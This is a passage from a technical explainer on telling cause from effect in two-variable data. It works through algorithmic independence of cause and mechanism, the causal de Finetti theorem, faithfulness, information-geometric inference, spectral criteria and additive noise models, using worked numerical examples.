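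The totals K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) and K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)) differ by at most a factor of two, up to a constant. A program can compute P(Y) and P(X | Y) from the joint distribution, so K(P(Y)) and K(P(X | Y)) are each at most K(P(X, Y)), and their sum is at most twice that. K(P(X, Y)) is at most K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)). The same argument works with X and Y exchanged.

Janzing and Schölkopf construct a case that reaches this limit. With illustrative numbers, let X be a row of 1,000 binary digits. A list of 1,000 random bits sets each digit's probability of being 1 to either 0.2 or 0.7. Y is a noisy copy of X, and a second list of 1,000 random bits sets each digit's probability of being flipped in copying to either 0.1 or 0.3. P(X) depends only on the first list and P(Y | X) only on the second, so describing them in the causal direction takes 2,000 bits.

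In P(Y), the probability of a 1 at each position is 0.26, 0.38, 0.58 or 0.66, depending on both lists. Describing P(Y) therefore takes 2,000 bits, and so does describing P(X | Y), for a total of 4,000. In general, N possible distributions of the cause and M possible mechanisms can produce up to N × M distributions of the effect and up to N × M reverse conditionals, so a description of either may have to pick out one of N × M possibilities. The number of observations needed to recover the lists grows only with the logarithm of their length, so the asymmetry can be detected without enormous samples.

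The two totals in the inequality can be equal, as they are when X is Gaussian and Y equals c times X plus independent Gaussian noise. P(X) has two parameters, its mean and spread, and the mechanism has three, c and the mean and spread of the noise. In the reverse direction, P(Y) also has two parameters, and P(X | Y), which is again a straight line plus Gaussian noise, has three. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* shows that knowing P(X | Y) does not shorten the description of P(Y). Both directions therefore satisfy the postulate, so it cannot determine which one is causal.

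The postulate can also reject both causal directions. Wendong and colleagues consider a Gaussian cause X with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and an effect Y that equals X plus Gaussian noise with the same σ. The postulate rejects the direction from X to Y because a joint description of the cause and the mechanism needs to include σ only once. It also rejects the reverse direction. Y has variance 2σ² and X given Y has variance σ²/2, so σ again appears in both factors. In such a case, the postulate implies a further causal link, such as a common origin of the two spreads. Wendong and colleagues propose a different rule, which permits mechanisms to share parameters and chooses the program that gives the shortest code for the data.

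### Constants and the precision of probabilities

The 20 bits in the flour example do not include the formulas. A program that describes the weights must also contain an instruction to add two bell curves, and a program for the reverse direction needs one to compute a sigmoid. The length of these instructions does not depend on the parameters, so it is part of the constant, but in any real programming language it would probably exceed 20 bits. With 1,000 bits per parameter, the totals would be 3,000 and 5,000 bits and the constant would no longer matter, but nobody knows the average weight of a bag of flour that precisely.

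There is also no natural threshold for how much shared information is too much. Janzing and Schölkopf compare choosing one to choosing a significance level in a statistical test. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) makes the threshold explicit by calling two strings independent up to k bits if they share at most k. Evidence against Y causing X is weak if P(Y) is simple, since P(Y) cannot share more information with P(X | Y) than it contains. For a model in which Y is an effect of X with additive noise, *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* therefore recommends rejecting Y as the cause when P(Y) has a long description.

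The complexity of a "true" distribution is a doubtful notion. The probability that a coin lands heads would have infinite complexity if it were a number that no program can compute, but low complexity if it were 1/π. Janzing and Schölkopf find it artificial to call one coin complex and the other simple on these grounds, and suggest describing probabilities only to a limited accuracy, so that the distribution of a binary variable always has low complexity.

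In the table of cities, the comparison depends on this accuracy. The exact probabilities are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 in the causal direction, and 0.56, 6/7 and 3/11 in the reverse direction. The causal direction looks only a few bits simpler, and only because the invented example uses round numbers. Rounded to two decimal places, each direction consists of three two-digit numbers, so the difference disappears.

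Another problem is that distributions estimated from a sample can share information even if the true distributions do not. With a continuous Y, for example, a sample usually contains each value only once. The estimate of P(X | Y) is defined only at these values, so it determines the estimate of P(Y). The inequality also cannot be checked directly, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) concludes that methods based on the inequality use it only as a "philosophical foundation" and that it does not guarantee they will find the right direction.

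Janzing and Schölkopf avoid using true distributions by applying the Markov condition to the observations themselves. Suppose X is always the same message of 1,000 random binary digits, and a machine produces Y by removing 100 digits from either the left or the right end. In one of two observations, Y lacks the right end of the message, and in the other it lacks the left end.

If Y caused X, a source would produce the torn messages and a machine would complete them. The first torn message would then not help to describe the second complete message, given the second torn one. But the first torn message contains exactly the 100 digits missing from the second, so it shortens that description by 100 bits, which rules out Y as the cause. If X is the cause, the first complete message should not help to describe the second torn one, given the second complete message. It does not, because the two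 complete messages are identical. Two observations are therefore enough to find the causal direction, provided the message is complex. For larger samples, Janzing and Schölkopf divide the data into two parts and apply the same test to the parts.

### Outliers

The algorithmic formulation also applies to unusual single observations. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* measures how anomalous an observation is by its randomness deficiency, which is how many fewer bits it takes to describe than a typical observation from the same distribution. A typical result of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits to describe. A run of 1,000 heads takes almost none, so its deficiency is close to 1,000 bits.

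If the mechanisms in a causal graph are independent, the deficiency of a joint observation is the sum of the deficiencies at each mechanism, up to a constant. An investigator can then trace an anomaly to the mechanism that behaved unusually. A weak outlier therefore does not cause a strong one unless the mechanism between them also malfunctions.

Both results fail if the cause is matched to the mechanism. Suppose a machine has a secret key of 1,000 random binary digits, and flips each input digit where the key has a 1. If the input happens to equal the key, the output is 1,000 zeros. The input looks random and the machine has worked correctly, but the output is an extreme outlier.

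A toy experiment replaced Kolmogorov complexity with the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. It used a chain of four variables, each the sum of the previous variable and a random number with ten decimal digits. The first variable was just its random number. The experimenters then corrupted one of the random numbers by setting all but one of its digits to zero. If they corrupted the first, the first variable became a round number. Otherwise, each variable looked unremarkable on its own, but the corrupted variable agreed with the one before it in nearly all its digits. The compression algorithm identified the corrupted variable in all 100 runs.

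## The probabilistic formulation: parameters drawn independently

The probabilistic definition of independence treats a cause and its mechanism as one random draw from many possible pairs. Suppose X causes Y, and each takes the value 0 or 1. One number, θ = P(X=1), fixes the distribution of the cause, and a pair of numbers, ψ = (P(Y=1 | X=0), P(Y=1 | X=1)), fixes the mechanism. Cause and mechanism are independent if θ and ψ are statistically independent, that is, if their joint distribution is p(θ)p(ψ). The two numbers in ψ may depend on each other, since both belong to the mechanism.

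The parameters can actually vary, as this definition requires. In the earlier example, an operator copied the setting 0.7341 from one machine's dial to another's. If the settings were rounded to 0.7, a single factory would not be enough to tell copying from coincidence, but the two settings would be perfectly correlated across a hundred factories whose operators all copied.

The variation can also lie in someone's beliefs. A Bayesian statistician describes uncertainty about θ and ψ by a prior, a probability distribution over their possible values before seeing the data. The prior respects the independence principle if learning the mechanism would not change the statistician's beliefs about the cause. Priors that seem reasonable can fail this requirement, as Janzing illustrates with a puzzle associated with Pearl. A host invites three guests, A, B and C, and considers all eight combinations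 of who comes equally likely. The host then learns that C will stay at home if both A and B are coming. This excludes one combination and leaves seven, each with probability 1/7. The probability that A comes falls from 1/2 to 3/7, and A's decision becomes dependent on B's, although C's habits influence neither of them. Janzing avoids this by assigning probabilities in causal order, first equally over the four combinations of A and B, and then equally over the options that remain for C.

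### Two environments

As in the earlier comparison of two countries, the mechanism stays fixed while the distribution of altitudes changes. X=1 means that a city is low, and Y=1 that it is warm. In one country half of the cities are low, and in the other, which is flatter, 90 per cent are.

| | First country | Flatter country |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
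| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| P(X=1 given Y=1) | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| P(X=1 given Y=0) | 0.2 | 0.69 |

One number has changed in the causal direction, but all three have changed together in the reverse direction. If temperature caused altitude, one process would have moved the share of warm cities from 0.5 to 0.74 while another moved the reverse conditionals to about 0.97 and 0.69. With that share of warm cities, no other values of those conditionals would have kept 0.2 and 0.8 unchanged, so two unconnected processes would have had to produce this combination by coincidence.

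Both reverse factors also change if the mechanism changes and the cause does not. Suppose that half of the cities remain low, but a warmer climate raises the chance of being warm from 0.2 to 0.4 for high cities and from 0.8 to 0.9 for low ones. P(Y=1) rises to 0.65, P(X=1 | Y=1) falls to 0.69 and P(X=1 | Y=0) falls to 0.14. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* proves that, for two variables, variation in either the cause or the mechanism is enough to identify the causal direction, provided that no accidental independences hide it. The proof concerns a whole population of environments. If there were only two environments and both factors had changed, every number in the table would differ between them under either factorization, and comparing them would do little to identify the direction.

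### The causal de Finetti theorem

A theorem about exchangeable data, meaning data whose joint probability does not depend on the order of the observations, makes this asymmetry testable. Exchangeable observations need not be independent. Suppose one urn holds 90 per cent black balls and another 10 per cent. A hidden coin flip selects an urn, and someone draws from it repeatedly, replacing the ball each time. Black then white is exactly as likely as white then black, but after one black ball, the chance that the next is black rises from 50 to 82 per cent, because the first ball is evidence about which urn was selected. In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables has a random parameter, like the choice of urn, that takes a value once. Given that value, the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

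Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2023), in *Causal de Finetti*, extend the result to pairs (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on. They impose two conditions on an infinite sequence of binary pairs:

1. The pairs are exchangeable.
2. For every n, the first n values of Y are independent of the next value of X, given the first n values of X.

The theorem is that both conditions hold if and only if there are statistically independent parameters θ and ψ such that

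P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ),

where the product runs over the N pairs, and μ and ν are the separate distributions of θ and ψ. De Finetti's original theorem, applied to pairs, gives only a single parameter for the joint distribution. The second condition splits it into one parameter for the cause and one for the mechanism, and makes them independent.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a hospital in which a patient's symptoms cause a doctor's diagnosis. If a patient's symptoms are already known, another patient's symptoms alone don't help predict the first patient's diagnosis. Knowing the other patient's diagnosis as well would help, because the two together show how this doctor diagnoses. Here θ describes which symptoms are common at the hospital, and ψ describes how the doctor diagnoses.

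The two countries satisfy the condition. If a coin flip chooses a country, which is not revealed, and two of its cities are picked at random, the second city is low with probability 0.76 when the first is low and 0.57 when the first is high. Once the first city's altitude is known, its temperature doesn't change these probabilities, because temperature depends only on altitude and a mechanism that both countries share. So Y₁ is independent of X₂ given X₁, as the theorem requires for X → Y.

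If temperature were the cause, the matching condition would be that X₁ is independent of Y₂ given Y₁, but this condition fails. When the first city is warm, the second is warm with probability 0.65 if the first is low, but only 0.54 if the first is high. A low first city is evidence that the country is the flatter one, which makes the second city more likely to be low and warm.

### Why one dataset is not enough

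The asymmetry vanishes if the parameters are known. An observer who knows which country the cities come from learns nothing about the second city from the first. Both cross-sample independences then hold trivially, whichever variable is the cause. In the formula, i.i.d. data correspond to distributions μ and ν that each put all their probability on a single value.

Not knowing the parameters makes the data exchangeable, but that isn't enough to make the condition testable. With data on a million cities from one country, we could estimate θ and ψ almost exactly, but we would still have only one draw of each, and we can't tell from one draw whether two quantities are correlated. Guo and colleagues therefore need many environments, each with its own independently drawn parameters. Their algorithm takes two observations from each environment and tests three hypotheses: X₁ is independent of Y₂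 given X₂ (which points to X → Y), X₁ is independent of Y₂ given Y₁ (which points to Y → X), and X₁ is independent of Y₁ (no link). It returns the hypothesis with the highest p-value.

An earlier version of the work, *Causal de Finetti* (2022), tested this on simulated binary pairs with between 100 and 4,000 environments, and the accuracy converged to 100 per cent. The method needs many environments because each one contributes a single data point to the tests. In the two-country example, reliably telling 0.65 from 0.54 would take roughly a thousand draws of a country. With many cities per country, an investigator could instead estimate each country's parameters and compare them directly. The 2022 version leaves finding a better trade-off between environments and observations to future work.

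For larger causal graphs, Guo and colleagues prove an analogous theorem with one independent parameter per variable. They also show that the whole graph is then identifiable, not just its Markov equivalence class. They prove both results for binary and categorical variables and conjecture that the representation also holds for continuous ones. The identifiability result assumes faithfulness across samples, meaning that the data contain no cross-sample independences beyond those the graph implies.

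Both sides of the two-variable theorem concern only probability. If a sequence passes the test for X → Y, its parameters are independent in that factorisation. Concluding that X causes Y also requires assuming that true causes and mechanisms have independent parameters and that no confounder links the two variables. The theorem makes the independence principle precise enough to test in a given factorisation, but it is not evidence that real systems satisfy the principle.

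### Hidden variables within each observation

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, add a layer to the model. Each observation n now has two hidden variables of its own, ηₙ, which influences Xₙ, and γₙ, which influences Yₙ together with Xₙ. Among people whose age X affects their height Y, for example, γₙ could be a person's genes. The parameter θ sets both the distribution of η and how X depends on it, and ψ does the same for γ and Y. The two factors become

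p(xₙ | θ) = ∫ p(xₙ | ηₙ, θ) p(ηₙ | θ) dηₙ and p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) = ∫ p(yₙ | xₙ, γₙ, ψ) p(γₙ | ψ) dγₙ.

Averaging over the hidden variables returns the causal de Finetti formula, so the extra layer implies no new independence between X and Y. It does describe where ignorance enters. Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that data are exchangeable but not i.i.d. whenever the observer does not know the mechanism or the distribution of the hidden variables. Hidden variables alone do not stop data from being i.i.d. For example, if someone tosses a coin before every draw to choose between two urns, the draws are still i.i.d. as long as the coin's bias is known.

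On this criterion they classify the Tübingen pairs, a benchmark of real two-variable datasets with known causal directions. They judge 74.4 per cent to be exchangeable, 10.3 per cent to have no clear hidden variable of unknown distribution, and 15.3 per cent to be time series. These figures depend on the two researchers' judgement of each dataset and describe what an observer knows. The cross-sample test remains unavailable, because each dataset is still one draw of θ and ψ. Brogueira and Figueiredo instead use the model to generate artificial pairs. They draw θ and ψ once per dataset, choosing among three shapes for the hidden distributions and eight families of functions for the mechanism. They then train a neural network on these pairs to recognise the causal direction.

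### Exact cancellations have probability zero

The standard argument for faithfulness also treats parameters as random. Suppose we draw the three effects in the earlier example of cancelling routes independently from continuous distributions. If the two effects along the indirect route are 2 and 3, the routes cancel only if the direct effect is exactly −6, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

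*Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995) proves the general statement for discrete variables. Every independence that the causal graph does not imply holds only if the parameters satisfy some polynomial equation. In the example the equation would be c + ab = 0, where a and b are the effects along the indirect route and c is the direct effect. The solutions of such an equation form a surface with no volume. A graph with finitely many variables has finitely many possible independences, so all these surfaces together still have no volume. Peter Spirtes and others had already shown the same for linear Gaussian models. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends the conclusion to distributions of any form by showing that unfaithful distributions are nowhere dense, meaning that every region in the space of distributions contains a smaller region with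 no unfaithful ones.

Meek's argument for faithfulness requires only a smooth prior, meaning one that puts no probability on any set of zero volume. The parameters could be strongly correlated and faithfulness would still hold with probability one. Independence without smoothness isn't sufficient. If each of the three effects were drawn independently from the values 2, 3 and −6, two of the 27 equally likely combinations would cancel exactly. The independence principle supports faithfulness when it excludes a process that adjusts one parameter to the others, since such a process could put all its probability on the surface where the effects cancel.

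The zero probability of exact failures is also only limited reassurance, because investigators have samples, not exact distributions. Few datasets are large enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.003 from zero. Meek had already noted that the interesting problems for learning from data concern near violations. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measure how common these are in linear Gaussian models. They fix a small threshold λ and count a distribution as a near-failure if some correlation or partial correlation that should be non-zero lies between −λ and λ. They then ask what share of the possible parameter values are near-failures when every effect is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Geometrically, each surface of exact failures thickens into a slab with volume. More variables add more slabs, and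 more complicated equations bend the surfaces so that the slabs fill more of the space.

The lower bounds of Uhler and colleagues show how fast this share grows. For a tree (a graph with no closed circuit of links) with p variables, the share is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1). The table gives the results for ten variables and λ = 0.01, which is about the smallest threshold that 10,000 observations can resolve, since sampling error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

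| Causal graph with ten variables | Minimum share of near-failures |
|---|---|
| Tree | 9% |
| Single closed circuit of links (ignoring arrows) | 37% |
| One cause, eight intermediates, one common effect | over 99.9% |

The prior in these calculations is independent and smooth, so exact failures of faithfulness have probability zero under it. Some of the near-failures are just weak effects, and in a tree all of them are. Allowing stronger effects would help, because drawing them between −r and r replaces λ with λ/r in the bounds, but Uhler and colleagues note that r would have to be very large. Their conclusion applies to the PC algorithm and possibly to other methods that test partial correlations. The probability-zero argument therefore supports faithfulness as a claim about exact distributions, but gives much weaker support to algorithms that rely on it with real samples.

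### Comparing two directions that fit equally well

Priors can also help when there is only one dataset from one environment. In an example from Janzing, a box has three openings at the top and three at the bottom. Top opening 1 branches to bottom openings 2 and 3, while top openings 2 and 3 both lead to bottom opening 1, so the box looks the same upside down. A ball has run through the channel between top opening 2 and bottom opening 1, but nobody saw in which direction. If it entered at the top, it chose opening 2 with probability 1/3 and then had only one way to go. If it entered at the bottom, it chose opening 1 with probability 1/3 and then took the branch to top opening 2 with probability 1/2, so the path has probability 1/6. The path is therefore twice as likely if the ball entered at the top. A prior that gave each of the four paths probability 1/4, whether the ball entered at the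 top or the bottom, would not favor either direction.

For statistical data, the corresponding quantity is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset averaged over the prior. Maximum likelihood uses only the best-fitting parameter values, and flexible models can fit equally well in both directions. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* defines one model for each direction, with separate priors for the cause and the mechanism, and selects the direction with the higher marginal likelihood.

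In the original table of 100 cities, independent priors break the tie between the two directions, but only slightly. If each of the three parameters has a uniform prior between 0 and 1 in both directions, nearly all the terms cancel, and the ratio of the marginal likelihoods is (57 × 45) / (61 × 41), or about 1.03, in favour of altitude as the cause. These numbers are the column and row totals (56 and 44, 60 and 40), each plus one. The ratio depends only on these totals and favours the variable with the more lopsided totals as the cause, because under uniform priors the overall rate of the effect is an average of two random numbers, which tends to fall near the middle. Collecting a million cities in the same proportions would leave the ratio at about 1.03.

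Even this preference disappears if the prior for the marginal distribution has density 6θ(1 − θ), which mildly favours values near one half, instead of being uniform. With the other two priors still uniform, all two-by-two probability tables are equally likely in both directions, so the marginal likelihoods are identical for every dataset. The parameters are independent in the causal direction and in the reverse direction, so both satisfy the principle. If environments drew their parameters in this way, the cross-sample test would fail too, since both of its conditions would hold.

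*Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* proves that if two equally flexible models, one for each causal direction, have the same marginal likelihood for every dataset, then each model's prior must still split into separate priors for cause and mechanism when translated into the other direction. If the translated prior makes cause and mechanism dependent, some datasets will have a higher marginal likelihood under one direction. That direction may still be wrong, and the difference may be small.

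The chance of choosing the wrong direction depends on how much the two models' predictions overlap. If the models and priors are correct and both directions are equally likely beforehand, this chance is ½(1 − D), where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions over datasets. D is 0 if the models predict the same datasets equally often and 1 if they never predict the same one. Methods that restrict the form of the mechanism aim for D = 1 by ruling out some distributions, whereas a prior can make those distributions unlikely without ruling them out.

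The paper's model for continuous variables, which passes random inputs through random smooth functions, separates the two causal directions far better than the two-by-two table does. In 100 datasets of 1,000 observations each, simulated from the model, the estimated error rate was about zero. The directions can be distinguished because a curve that rises and then falls reaches the same height twice, so a given value of the effect often goes with several separate clusters of cause values, while the reverse is less common.

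It also comes from the prior. Real mechanisms need not resemble random smooth functions, but the paper bounds the effect of a mismatch on the error rate. The true error rate differs from the calculated one by at most half the sum of two distances, one for each direction, between the datasets that the world produces and those that the model predicts. If the model is nearly right, the calculated rate is too, but if both distances approach their maximum of 1, the bound allows any error rate. The paper acknowledges that the choice of prior is subjective. The independence principle requires separate priors for cause and mechanism but does not determine what either should be, and in the table of cities this choice decided whether the data favoured altitude.

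## Tests on a single distribution: slopes, spectra and noise

Data from one environment cannot show whether cause and mechanism vary together from case to case. But a single mechanism can have many parts. A curve has a slope at every point, and a filter amplifies each frequency by a different factor. The cause also has a value for each part, such as the density of observations at that point or the power at that frequency. Several methods therefore require a feature of the cause and a feature of the mechanism to be uncorrelated across the parts. This measurable condition replaces the requirement that cause and mechanism contain no information about each other.

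This condition is not equivalent to algorithmic independence. Two uncorrelated lists of numbers can still share information, and two short, unrelated lists can be strongly correlated by chance. The condition works best as a substitute when the mechanism has many parts that vary irregularly.

### Slopes

Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) applies when the effect is an exact, invertible function of the cause. Suppose that test drivers brake from speeds spread evenly between zero and some top speed, and that the braking distance grows as the square of the speed. If both are measured as shares of their largest values, the speed X is uniform between 0 and 1 and the distance is Y = X². Half of the drivers brake from less than half the top speed, and they stop within a quarter of the longest distance. Half of the distances therefore fall in the first quarter of the range, where the inverse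 function, X = √Y, is steepest. If the distance caused the speed, the distribution of distances would have to be matched to the function, with the distances concentrated where the function is steep.

Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, express the absence of such a coincidence as an equation. If X causes Y through an increasing function f from [0, 1] onto [0, 1], then approximately

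∫ p(x) log f′(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx,

where f′ is the slope of f and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The left side is the average log slope over the observations, and the right side is the average over the whole range, with every point counting equally. Their difference is the covariance between the density of the cause and the log slope. The table gives the values for the braking example, using natural logarithms.

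| | Speed causes distance | Distance causes speed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | y = x² | x = √y |
| Slope | 2x | 1/(2√y) |
| Density of the supposed cause | 1 | 1/(2√y) |
| Average log slope over the observations | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Average log slope over the range | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.50 |

The asymmetry holds for every such function except a straight line:

1. The inverse function has the reciprocal slope at each point, so reversing the direction changes the sign of the average log slope over the observations.
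2. A function from [0, 1] onto [0, 1] has an average slope of 1. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the average log slope over the range is negative in both directions.
3. If the equation holds in the causal direction, the average over the observations is also negative there. In the reverse direction it is positive while the average over the range is negative, so the covariance is positive.

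The method computes only C, the average log slope from X to Y over the observations. It infers that X causes Y if C is negative (−0.31 in the example) and that Y causes X if C is positive. C equals the differential entropy of Y minus that of X. Differential entropy measures how evenly a continuous variable is spread, so the method selects the less evenly spread variable as the effect.

The method's name comes from a geometric form of the equation. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. When the equation holds, the effect's distance from a uniform distribution equals the cause's distance plus the distance the effect would have if the cause were uniform. In the example, this is 0.31 = 0 + 0.31. The sum resembles Pythagoras's theorem for squared lengths, so information geometry describes the cause and the function as orthogonal.

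*Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* (Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf, 2015) gives a physical example. Particles fly towards an uneven wall and bounce off at slightly different angles. Their positions contain no information about the wall before the collision, but they do afterwards. The positions typically become less evenly spread, so someone who expected entropy to increase with time could mistake the end of the process for its beginning.

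### Why the logarithm of the slope

*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) gives two further reasons for the rule. The average slope over the range is 1, so the slope can be far above 1 on only a small share of the range, but it can be below 1 on most of it. The share with a log slope of at least c is at most e^(−c). The same bound applies to the probability that the log slopes of a sample add up to at least c, if the points are picked evenly at random without regard to the function. In 100 braking tests, the log slopes of the inverse function add up to about 31. If the distances were the cause and had been picked this way, the probability of a sum this large would be less than one in ten trillion.

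The other reason comes from counting functions. Suppose the data lie on a fine grid and, between two neighbouring observations, X rises by three steps and Y by one. Three non-decreasing functions from X to Y fit this gap, because the single rise in Y can occur at any of the three steps. Only one function from Y to X fits it. In general, the ratio of the two counts is the rise in X divided by the rise in Y. Suppose also that a function is picked at random from all those on the grid, and the values of the cause are then picked uniformly at random. As the grid becomes finer, comparing the likelihoods of the two directions gives exactly the IGCI rule. Janzing also derives IGCI from the rule of assigning probabilities in causal order, which he applied to the ball and the box.

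Both reasons rely on arbitrary choices being spread evenly over the range. This is an additional assumption, because the independence principle does not specify how causes are distributed.

### The choice of scale

Suppose the drivers brake from high speeds more often, so that the density of the speeds is 2x. The distances are then spread evenly, and the data look exactly as they would if evenly spread distances caused speeds through the square root function. C is +0.19, so the method infers the wrong direction. The density of the speeds and the slope of the function are both 2x, even though the choice of speeds had nothing to do with the physics of braking.

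Changing the scale can reverse this answer. C depends on the units, since measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres would add log 100, or about 4.6. IGCI must therefore rescale the variables according to a reference distribution. With a uniform reference, the smallest and largest values become 0 and 1. With a Gaussian reference, each variable is divided by its standard deviation, which adds log σ_X − log σ_Y to C. In the example with more fast drivers, this changes C from +0.19 to −0.01, so the method narrowly infers that speed causes distance. The uniform reference is sensitive to outliers. One more car braking from twice the top speed would halve the other rescaled speeds and divide the other rescaled distances by four, changing C from +0.19 to −0.50.

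Daniušis and colleagues found that the two references rarely disagreed in their experiments. Mooij and colleagues treat the reference as prior knowledge about the range of the variables, without which the problem is not well defined.

In simulations, Daniušis and colleagues combined five distributions of the cause with five functions and drew 100 datasets of 1,000 observations from each combination. Without noise, the method was wrong every time in four combinations. In all four, the cause was concentrated where the function was steepest, for example near 1 for x² and x³. For an irregular function made of five random S-shaped curves, accuracy ranged from 85 to 100 per cent, depending on the distribution of the cause. The method was always right in the remaining combinations. A single peak in the cause's distribution can easily coincide with a steep stretch of the function, but this is unlikely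 to happen repeatedly when there are many irregular peaks and many steep stretches.

They also tested the method on water levels of the Rhine, which 22 German stations recorded every 15 minutes from 1990 to 2008. Upstream levels influence downstream levels, so the correct direction is known for all 231 pairs of stations. The method was right for 189 pairs (82 per cent) with a uniform reference and 193 (84 per cent) with a Gaussian one. But these pairs all come from one river, so they provide much less evidence than 231 unrelated pairs would.

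The theory requires an exact function, but the Rhine data contain noise, especially for distant stations. Daniušis and colleagues proved that a sufficiently small amount of noise does not change the answer, but they warn that the method may fail completely when there is a lot. Rounding also causes problems, because it can give two observations the same value of X, which makes the slope between them undefined.

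### Linear relations in many dimensions

A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so C is zero after rescaling and IGCI cannot choose a direction. A linear mechanism with many inputs can still amplify them by different amounts. Suppose four microphones with signal powers of 1, 1, 9 and 9 feed a mixing desk, which multiplies these powers by 1, 4, 1 and 4. The outputs have powers of 1, 4, 9 and 36, an average of 12.5. This equals the average input power, 5, times the average amplification, 2.5, because the amplification is uncorrelated with the input power.

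In the reverse direction, the average power of the supposed inputs is 12.5 and the average amplification is 0.625 (from 1, 1/4, 1 and 1/4). Their product is 7.8, but the actual average power at the microphones is only 5, because the reverse mechanism turns down exactly the channels that the desk turned up.

Janzing, Hoyer and Schölkopf (2009), in *Telling cause from effect based on high-dimensional observations*, generalise this to any linear mechanism Y = AX, where X and Y are lists of numbers and A is a matrix. Their trace condition is approximately

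τ(AΣAᵀ) = τ(Σ) τ(AAᵀ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of X, Aᵀ is the transpose of A, and τ is the average of the diagonal entries. The measure of violation, Δ, is the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right side. It is 0 in the causal direction of the microphone example and −0.45 in the reverse direction. With noise, Δ can also be positive in the reverse direction, so the method chooses the direction in which Δ is closer to zero.

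The justification is a theorem about random rotations. If A is fixed and the orientation of Σ is drawn uniformly at random, the probability of a violation of any given size falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. A deliberate choice can break the condition. If a sound engineer turned up the two quiet microphones fourfold and left the loud ones alone, Δ would be −0.65 in the causal direction and +0.21 in the reverse, and the method would infer that the desk's output caused the sound at the microphones.

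In simulations with random matrices and little noise, the method was reliable with as few as five dimensions and ten observations. With ten dimensions and 1,000 observations, its accuracy dropped markedly as the noise increased. Much of this loss came from estimating the covariance matrices, since accuracy was much higher with the exact matrices. *Testing whether linear equations are causal* (2012) extends the method to samples with fewer observations than dimensions and adds a significance test, although its theory covers only noise-free relations. *Testing Causality for High Dimensional Data* (2023) proves further bounds on how close Δ and related measures come to zero in the causal direction.

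### Time series

The four microphones could equally be four frequency bands of a single signal that passes through a filter. This is the idea behind the spectral independence criterion of Shajarisales, Janzing and colleagues (2015), in *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems*. Let S_X(ν) be the power of the input at frequency ν, and let |h(ν)|² be the factor by which the filter multiplies that power. The criterion is

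⟨S_X |h|²⟩ = ⟨S_X⟩ ⟨|h|²⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over all frequencies. The ratio of the left side to the right, ρ, is 1 if the input power and the amplification are uncorrelated. With the numbers from the mixing desk, ρ is 1 in the causal direction and 0.64 in the reverse. Shajarisales and colleagues prove that the product of the two ratios is always below 1 unless the filter amplifies all frequencies equally, and they infer the direction with the larger ratio. They also show that the criterion is the limit of the trace condition for long series. *Cause-effect inference through spectral independence in linear dynamical systems* (2021) connects it to IGCI by expressing it in the same geometric terms.

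The usual alternative for time series is Granger causality, which infers that X influences Y if the past of X improves predictions of Y beyond what the past of Y already provides. If an instrument delays one of the recordings by an unknown amount, X may no longer appear to come before Y. A delay does not change the power at any frequency, so it does not affect the spectral criterion. However, a filter designed so that its amplification matches the spectrum of the input would mislead the spectral criterion but not Granger causality. In electrical recordings from two structures of the rat hippocampus, Shajarisales and colleagues found that their criterion identified the direction of influence better than Granger causality did.

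### Additive noise

Most relations are noisy, and a different family of methods uses the noise as evidence. Independent noise alone fits both directions, as in the two simulations of the cities, so the additive noise model is more restrictive:

Y = f(X) + E, with E statistically independent of X.

In an additive noise model, the cause may change the average of the effect in any way, but the spread and shape of the distribution around that average must stay the same. Suppose parcels weigh anything from 0 to 10 kilograms with equal probability, and a scale is off by up to 1 kilogram in either direction, also with equal probability, whatever the parcel weighs. In the reverse direction, a reading of 5 kilograms means the parcel weighs between 4 and 6, but a reading of 10.5 means it weighs between 9.5 and 10. The uncertainty about the weight depends on the reading, so no additive noise model fits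 from the reading to the weight.

The best-known exception is a linear function with a Gaussian cause and Gaussian noise, for which the model fits equally well in both directions. If the parcels' weights have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, the weights of parcels with the same reading are also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about 0.89 kilograms at every reading. Mooij and colleagues cite a proof by Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen that every exception belongs to one of five classes. If two values of the cause produce the same average effect, as in a curve that rises and then falls, the direction is always identifiable.

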